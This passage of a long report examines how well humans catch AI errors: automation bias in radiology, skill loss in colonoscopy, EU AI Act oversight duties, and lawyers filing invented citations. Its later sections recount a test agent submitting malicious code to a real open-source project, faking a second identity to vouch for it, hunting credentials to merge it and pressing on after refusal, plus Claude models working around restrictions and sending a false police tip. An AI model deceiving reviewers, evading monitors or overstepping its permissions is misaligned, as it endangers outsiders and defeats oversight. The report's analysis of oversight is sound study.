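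The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal scans that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they read unaided. The tool displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. On one normal scan, where no mark scored above 35%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without the tool to two with it.

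People may therefore be much better at dismissing an AI's false alarms than at noticing its omissions, because a missed cancer leaves no mark for the doctor to examine. This is a problem for any human check that only reviews the AI's output, since the most dangerous error may be something the AI left out.

Sánchez classes the evidence of harm from automation bias as a signal from single or limited studies, and notes that the harm's size and duration remain unknown. Telling people about automation bias may not prevent it. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of the bias, but in a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

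### Judging first and getting feedback

A common proposal is to make doctors decide before they see the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* relays advice that a safer workflow may need radiologists to read the image unaided first and record that reading in writing. Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit from judging first, but they ran only one small experiment on one task, and they note that the practice might still preserve doctors' skills, though it takes extra time.

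Experts in education held on to their first judgements better. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's scores with its reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with errors of at least two points on a five-point scale.

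Experts objected to the 26 planted errors 44% of the time, and to correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A four-point error turns the best possible score into the worst or the reverse, so experts missed nearly half of the largest possible errors.

The heart-sound participants' 58% catch rate is higher than this, but they would have caught 50% by guessing at random. The education experts did clearly better than chance, because they objected to wrong scores more than four times as often as to right ones. Some of their misses may reflect a difference of opinion, since Dong and colleagues had one researcher set the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments, and the experts often disagreed with one another.

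The planted errors rarely moved the experts' own scores towards the wrong answer. Experts revised 21% of their scores after seeing a wrong AI score and 17% after seeing a correct one, and only about a sixth of the revisions on planted errors went in the wrong direction. This protects against AI errors if the expert's score is the one used. It helps much less if the AI's score takes effect unless someone objects, because the 56% of planted errors that drew no objection would then stand. Every expert gave a score before seeing the AI's, so the study can't show whether that order made the difference.

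People might also improve if they learned when the AI had been wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies from the 2024 review and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, people working with AI did 0.17 standard deviations worse without this feedback and 0.12 better with it. When the AI also explained its answers, they did 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. The estimates are uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, but the results suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them.

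Feedback about patients may be too indirect to have this effect. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

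The physicians' treatment choices made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "highly sensitive" group received the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only. Real outcomes are even harder to learn from, because a cancer missed at screening may take up to two years to be discovered.

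### Breast screening with a working AI

The best evidence for combining doctors with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 105,900 women. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

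*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 under standard reading. Interval cancers, the study's main outcome, are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. According to Sánchez, radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading.

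The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more but did not establish a decrease. The improvement in the share of cancers found is statistically clearer. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Even so, this large trial reduced the number of readings with no loss of safety on its main measure, a much stronger result than any from the small experiments on automation bias.

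But MASAI compared two complete ways of screening, and its AI was working. It didn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, and its main result is compatible with very different answers. In the following invented example, the AI normally marks 85% of cancers:

| | Readers who rely on the AI | Readers who search independently |
|---|---|---|
| Find, of cancers the AI marks | 90% | 81% |
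| Find, of cancers the AI doesn't mark | 27% | 78% |
| Find overall when the AI marks 85% | about 80.5% | about 80.5% |
| Find overall when the AI marks only 50% | 58.5% | 79.5% |

Both groups of readers would produce the same trial result while the AI worked. If a fault then caused the AI to mark only 50% of cancers, the readers who relied on it would miss twice as many cancers as the others. A hospital can't use a trial of a working system to find out which kind of readers it has.

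The design of the combined system adds another risk. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low risk score, the scan may get one reader instead of two, and that reader may see no mark on it. The human check is then weakest where the AI has failed. When the AI's scores are accurate, the same design is efficient because radiologists spend their time on the scans that need it most. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided up the work, but they were comparing different studies, so this doesn't show that the division caused the improvement.

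### Loss of skill

Even a doctor who catches an AI's errors today may lose the ability through lack of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and step in when it fails. Their skills fade without practice, yet the situations they must step into are unusual and demand more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need operators to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

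Some early data come from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI tools can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4% of those they performed without the tool in the three months afterwards.

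The comparison was not randomised, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, but other differences may have contributed. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per patient also fell, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Doctors generally find more with the AI switched on. In a review of 44 randomised trials cited by Zhou, doctors detected adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without.

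In one of several replies to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the drop as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

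In a Japanese study, by contrast, doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance in later procedures without AI, according to Okumura and colleagues' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). This suggests that they may have learned something from the tool. Doctors in the study worked both with and without AI throughout, which might explain the difference from Poland, but the Polish doctors also continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. Okumura and colleagues advise caution because the studies of skill loss differ too much in length, population and method to settle the question.

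If skill loss is real, it also distorts the comparison between doctors using AI and doctors working alone. If doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, the AI would appear to help even if it only restored what they had lost. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about randomised trials in which the doctors treating the control group have already used AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work or simulations with the AI switched off, and track performance with and without it separately. A hospital that started recording unaided performance before introducing the AI would also have a baseline unaffected by it.

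## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the duty to check

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for many AI systems used in the European Union. It lists what the person overseeing a system must be able to do, but sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors that person must catch.

### What the law requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, education, employment and border control. Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider has to document that assessment.

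The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people who do the overseeing must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

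- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, which are obvious uses for such a system. The second check also adds little if both people are likely to mistake the same lookalikes for the person sought.

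The deployer has its own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the authorities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the people assigned to oversight are able to do it.

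### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The original date for the high-risk uses in Annex III was 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards for compliance and the national enforcement authorities were late.

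Some systems may be exempt for much longer. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private employer could therefore use a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 for years without the tool ever being subject to Article 14. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

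The same regulation softened the more general duty on AI literacy. Companies that provide or use AI must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### A capacity to oversee

Once the duties apply, a provider will have to show that people can oversee its system, but not that they catch any particular share of its errors. Under Article 14, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks, with no numerical target. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act requires no such figure for the person checking the system.

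In a hypothetical case, an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, a use that Annex III covers. The employer receives 1,000 applications, and a recruiter reads the 50 that the tool ranks highest. The provider has done everything on the list above. The recruiter can see the reasons for each score, has read a warning about automation bias, can reject any of the 50, and can switch the tool off. Her employer has trained her and given her the authority to overrule the tool.

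Now suppose that 200 of the applicants have taken a career break and are, on average, as well qualified as the rest. They should get about ten of the 50 places, but the tool has learned to score career breaks lower and gives them three. The recruiter may spot every weak candidate among the 50 and still miss this error, because it affects only people she never sees. Radiologists had a similar problem with cancers that their AI left unmarked.

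She could also read some of the rejected applications. If she picks 20 of the 950 at random, there is about a 14% chance that they include at least one of the seven people wrongly left out. That application would probably look like a borderline rejection. To see the pattern, somebody has to compare selection rates between groups, preferably across many vacancies. Article 14 requires that overseers can detect "anomalies", so a regulator might insist that the provider supply this comparison. But the text doesn't mention such a comparison, and a provider could plausibly claim to comply without it.

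### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues offer one way to define "effective" oversight. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions. Articles 14 and 26 address three of them, and the recruiter could still fall short on any of the four.

| Condition | What it means | Nearest duty in the Act | How the recruiter could fall short |
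|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | Override, stop button, authority | She can't restore applicants she doesn't know about |
| Epistemic access | She understands the system and the situation well enough | Understanding, interpretation, training | She sees the reasons for each score but not the pattern |
| Self-control | She can stay attentive and act on her own judgement | Awareness of automation bias, support | She has 40 vacancies to fill this week |
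| Fitting intentions | She wants the oversight to work | None | Her bonus depends on filling them quickly |

A law can't easily make someone care about finding errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that overseers may be more likely to have good intentions if their work is more motivating and satisfying. Employers could also change bonuses that give overseers a conflicting interest.

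These conditions help an employer find the weak points in a check, but they don't show what share of errors it catches either. Whether the recruiter understands the system "well enough" depends on which errors she is supposed to catch, and the employer can find out only by testing her on examples of those errors.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements for human oversight by how much they let the person affect the computation. They use a concept from computer science called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the option to halt the program doesn't count as an answer.

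If the program asks no real questions, the person's role is trivial monitoring. The recruiter can accept or reject the tool's list but can't change it. If the program asks exactly one real question and the answer becomes the output, the person takes an endpoint action. For example, the tool offers 50 names and the recruiter chooses whom to interview. If the program can ask any number of real questions, Chiodo and colleagues call this involved interaction. The tool might ask how to treat career breaks before it ranks anyone, use the answer, then ask more questions. In the mathematical theory, the three arrangements correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction.

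A program that can consult the same oracle repeatedly can solve more problems than one that must stop after a single answer. Chiodo and colleagues infer from this that involved interaction gives a person of a given ability the best chance to notice and correct problems. In the recruitment example, involved interaction could have prevented the error, but only if the tool's questions had covered career breaks.

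Trivial monitoring can fail even when the person can stop the machine. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The operator could brake or steer at any time, but was looking down. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before it.

Chiodo and colleagues read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as ruling out trivial monitoring, but object that the law doesn't specify what should replace it. They would make endpoint action the minimum and involved interaction the ideal. They also concede that after many exchanges between person and machine, it becomes hard to establish whose input caused a bad result.

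Chiodo and colleagues' classification measures how much influence a person could have, which may be very different from how much the person does have. A recruiter who has to answer fifty questions per vacancy may start clicking through them, as many users of Claude Code did with permission prompts. The paper lists fatigue among the risks of involved interaction.

Courts can consider how heavily people rely on an automated output in practice. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to an agency's credit score because lenders relied on it heavily, even though the lender formally made the decision. An employer whose recruiter always follows the ranking could face a similar argument even before Article 14 applies.

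### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) doubts that rules of this kind work. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input. Green finds two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. And because the policies assume that they can, they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who reviews each decision, and both the agency and the algorithm's vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong.

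Green's first claim is too strong if it means that human review never helps, since it seems to have helped in Michigan's fraud cases. But he is right that these policies rely on a catch rate that nobody has measured, and the rates in the experiments on doctors and coding agents were mostly poor. His second claim is about politics and harder to test, but it fits the evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human is involved.

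Green proposes to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications democratically, and the agency could proceed only with approval. An agency that wanted to use the applicant-ranking tool would therefore have to test its recruiters on known errors, including wrongly excluded applicants, before relying on their oversight.

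The AI Act partly does what Green proposes, since a provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it. But providers of recruitment tools do this assessment themselves and need no public approval. Green's scheme also has limits, because a test on known errors is weak evidence about new ones, and public reviewers may be no better than recruiters at spotting a flawed system.

The legislators' main reply is that Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. The provider of the ranking tool should have found the penalty for career breaks when it examined its data, before any recruiter saw a list. On this view, the recruiter is one safeguard among several, and is useful even if he or she catches only a modest share of errors.

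Defenders of the Act can add that no single catch rate would suit AI systems for both lifts and job applications. General wording lets technical standards set different tests for different systems, and lets regulators demand more as the evidence improves. This is a reasonable way to write a law, but the standards are late, and it is unclear whether they will require anyone to measure how well overseers perform.

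The reply about other safeguards only partly answers Green. If the recruiter deals mainly with errors that the provider's own tests missed, the relevant catch rate is her rate on those errors. They are likely to be harder to spot than the average error, so a rate measured on ordinary mistakes would probably overstate how many of them she catches.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers had a duty to check their work long before generative AI. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a recent change to one state's court rules, which now also require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. This check is far easier than the recruiter's. A lawyer has the training and authority to do it, risks a penalty for not doing it, and can look up a citation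 in minutes.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the story would teach lawyers and other professionals to avoid similar mistakes.

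Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, with roughly 90% of the decisions from that year. The total was 1,398 by early May 2026. On 10 October it was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The database grew by about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October.

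Of the 50 most recent decisions the database included in early May, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. In three of the lawyers' cases, the database lists a specialised legal research product as the source. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such products gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time. Output from professional tools therefore still needs to be checked.

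The Supreme Court of Georgia decided one of the most serious cases of 2026, *Payne v. State*, on 5 May. Charlotin's database records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. The Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back. It also barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and required 12 hours of further legal education.

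None of this shows how often lawyers fail to check, because the database contains only failures that somebody detected and a court wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing. If courts record half of the filings with invented material, about 2,200 recorded cases would mean 4,400 such filings. These could be what remained of 440,000 drafts with invented material after filers corrected 99% of them, or of 5,500 after they corrected 20%. The number of recorded cases could be growing because of more AI use, more careless use, or more judges looking for the problem.

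The database shows that a legal duty backed by penalties hasn't eliminated citations to nonexistent cases, even though anyone can catch one by searching for the case. It probably also undercounts subtler errors, such as misrepresenting a real case, because someone has to read the case to find them.

These failures come to light because others check a filing after the lawyer does. The opposing side gains from exposing an invented case, and the judge has to rule on the argument. This makes court filings safer than the lawyer's catch rate alone would suggest, but it shifts work to others. Bloomberg Government reports that judges complain this work distracts them from the merits of their cases. Later checkers can also make the same mistake. In *Payne*, the trial judge should have been a check on the prosecutor. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on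 authorities that didn't exist.

The applicants whom the ranking tool wrongly excluded have no comparable opponent to challenge its output for them. The Act will entitle them to know that the employer used a high-risk system and to ask what part it played in the decision. But each applicant sees only their own rejection, and only someone who can compare it with the other 999 applications can see the pattern.

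## The open-source maintainer who refused an AI agent's code

In open-source software projects, the public can watch humans check code. Anyone can read the source code and propose changes, but a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, must approve each change before it enters the program. In July 2026 an AI agent submitted malicious code to one of these projects and tried to deceive the maintainer into accepting it. The diagnostic systems and the applicant-ranking tool made mistakes that their overseers might miss, whereas this agent tried to stop people from noticing what was wrong with its code.

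### How a project accepts outside code

Many projects keep their code on the website GitHub. A contributor edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainer to merge the edits into the original. Other users can read and comment on the proposed edits. The maintainer can merge the request, ask for changes or close it. If the maintainer does nothing, the code stays out, so the check is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

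A maintainer who approves malicious code can harm many other people, because everyone who installs the next version also installs that code. Security experts call this a supply-chain attack. Maintainers have a reason to approve contributions, though, because many projects rely on outsiders to fix bugs.

### The July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times across two versions of the network. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence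 of real-world harm.

Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the worst run involved Mythos 5 and lasted 34.5 hours. After failing to get into the network by the permitted routes, the agent began searching the public internet, where coincidental matches led it to two developers unrelated to the test. It wrongly concluded that the network would install one developer's software and that malicious code in that software would let the agent in. It then submitted a change that looked useful but contained malicious code.

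Reuters (2026) reported that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation, and then vouched for the change under a second invented identity. Demir thought both were human. He told Reuters that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, and then stood by his warning. The maintainer closed the request "for security reasons".

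AISI did not know about this exchange while it was happening. On 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour.

### The test conditions

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the AI companies' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The companies don't sell the models in this configuration. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had no live monitoring that could block an action. In some runs, including the worst one, it had also given the agent the wrong instructions, which ruled out the intended way into the network. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this made the task very difficult, if not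 impossible, within the rules. But AISI notes that some agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions.

In August AISI could not say whether the agent had thought its targets were real people or part of the test. To investigate, its researchers replayed the worst run with simulated internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They paused the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm real people. But when the researchers let it resume the task with all 16, it continued attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 replays. When they also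 added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues see signs of motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments all favoured the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human developers keep such a file. The researchers caution that they rely on the model's stated reasoning, which they can't verify.

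The maintainer faced the same false claims regardless of what the agent believed about its surroundings. Those beliefs matter more to someone who checks an agent by reading its reasoning. After a similar incident in one of its own tests, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable. This is a good reason to hide an agent's explanations from the system that checks it, as Anthropic does with the classifier in Claude Code.

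### Responses from the developers and METR

Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Its researchers suggest that the model has a kind of "momentum", in which its notes and earlier actions imply that its current course is already approved (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*). Anthropic reports that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

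AISI found a similar improvement in 100 invented scenarios, but can't tell what caused it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which may be why they behaved well. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for the later GPT-6 Astra. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

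AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review. In November it was sharing the transcripts with METR for that review. The two detailed analyses available by then came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model.

### Why the check held

The maintainer could refuse the code without anyone's permission and without winning the argument. However persuasive the agent's invented people were, the code couldn't reach the project's users through the pull request until the maintainer merged it. Gooding recounts that in one of Anthropic's tests, the same model needed no such approval to upload a malicious package directly to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

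The check also benefited from evidence the agent didn't control. The agent could invent people to praise the code, but it couldn't choose who else read the request or change what the code did when someone ran it. A second reviewer who relied on the agent's description would have added much less.

Demir's caution also protected him, because he ran the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained control there, but it didn't escape or obtain any login details. If he had run the code on his everyday computer, the agent could have gained access to his files and accounts.

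AISI nevertheless wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow", because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Some of that vigilance was luck, since Demir was looking for projects because he could not find an internship, and nobody had asked him to review this one. AISI credits a human reviewer with catching the code, but in Reuters' account the maintainer "eventually agreed" with Demir. Whether the maintainer would have refused without Demir's warning is unknown.

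The agent also tried to get around the maintainer's decision. SC Media reports that it sought login details to merge the code itself and tried to get other people's AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI couldn't establish whether the developers opened the messages the agent sent them. If one of these attempts had succeeded, the maintainer's power to refuse might have made no difference.

The agent did not give up after the refusal. Deutscher quotes Anthropic's finding that the model was still pressing for approval when the run ended because it had used up its token budget (a limit on how much text it can process). With a larger budget, it would have kept pressing. Maintainers may also face retaliation. Anthropic describes an earlier case in which another agent published a personal attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code.

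External obstacles do seem to restrain Mythos 5. In the invented scenarios where it stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical barriers, while Opus 5's was mostly about the attack being harmful or out of scope. A maintainer who refuses code from a model like Mythos 5 may therefore be preventing harm that the model's training would not have prevented.

### What one catch proves

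One catch in one attempt is very little evidence of how often maintainers would catch such code. If they caught it only 5% of the time, a single attempt would still end in a catch one time in twenty. That is not unlikely enough to rule out a 5% catch rate by the usual 95% standard, so the incident is compatible with any rate from 5% to 100%.

More generally, if reviewers catch all of n independent attempts, the lowest catch rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is

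0.05^(1/n)

This lower limit rises quickly at first, but proving a very high catch rate takes a very long record:

| Attempts, all caught | Lowest compatible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The benefits agency in the earlier example needed a catch rate of about 99.9%. Demonstrating that rate would take almost 3,000 attempts without a miss.

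The agent's revised code and repeated request don't count as further independent attempts, because the people judging them had already seen the warning. Prior beliefs don't justify the inference either. Someone who began by treating every catch rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely should raise their average estimate from 50% to 67% after one catch, but should still see a one-in-four chance that the true rate is below 50%.

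Maintainers who have caught many attacks might still miss the next one, because an attacker can learn from each refusal. An attacker can also target many projects. If maintainers independently refused 95% of malicious requests, an agent that sent one to each of 50 projects would still have a 92% chance of at least one approval. Gooding warns that maintainers already short of time may struggle if agents repeat the same approach across many projects.

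The public record may also be misleading, because a maintainer who has been deceived doesn't know there is anything to report. AISI had this agent's transcripts, so it could look for successes as well as failures. It is also auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. Outsiders would rarely have the transcripts of a real attacker's agent.

### Persuasion and approval

Experiments on persuasion have larger samples, but they measure something different. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

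*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that hidden persuasion had much less effect in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, its covert arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

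The 1-point result is less reassuring than it might seem, because the agent on GitHub used a different kind of deception. The covert chatbot hid that it was trying to persuade anyone, whereas the agent openly argued for approval but lied about who was arguing and what the code did. In that respect it was closer to the open conversation, though neither version of the experiment measured the effect of invented witnesses.

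Approving code also differs from changing a political opinion. People may have held a view on economic policy for years, whereas a maintainer usually has no settled view of a stranger's code. The maintainer needs to approve the code only once, and might do so out of tiredness or politeness without being convinced. If the maintainer regrets it a week later, users may already have installed the code. An average shift in opinion is a poor measure of this danger, because an attacker who can approach many maintainers needs only one to say yes.

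The donation result is more relevant because giving money is an action that a person has to take only once. But a maintainer is supposed to look for hidden dangers, while a donor has no particular reason to. The result shows that AI can be very good at getting people to act, but not how often it could get a careful reviewer to approve malicious code.

Unlike people deciding what to think about economic policy, maintainers can test many of the claims about a piece of code by running it in isolation. The agent's replies made Demir doubt a correct conclusion, but they couldn't change what the code did in his test. A project could require such a test for every outside contribution instead of relying on a student happening to run one. However, some malicious code behaves harmlessly under test, so a clean result would not prove that a contribution was safe.

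## AI actions on real websites that no person had approved

The open-source maintainer could stop the agent's code because nothing entered the project without approval. In other cases in 2026, AI models acted on real websites before anyone could refuse. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes such cases involving the company's Claude models. In one, a model sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the police learned of it 81 days later.

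### What reached real websites

Anthropic groups the cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and that a state agency charged the fee. Some cases involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

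Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence": when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Nobody outside the company knows how often this happened. Rijo points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the share of runs affected, or the number of reviewed transcripts (records of what a model did in each run). The four categories could contain a handful of cases or hundreds.

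### How Anthropic found the cases

Most of the cases came from a transcript review that Anthropic began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests, where internet access is supposed to be off, and later added tests that deliberately give Claude internet access. Anthropic first looked for anything as serious as the break-ins it had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found none, then looked for milder cases. Rijo reports that the review is continuing and now also covers Anthropic's internal use of Claude and training environments with internet access.

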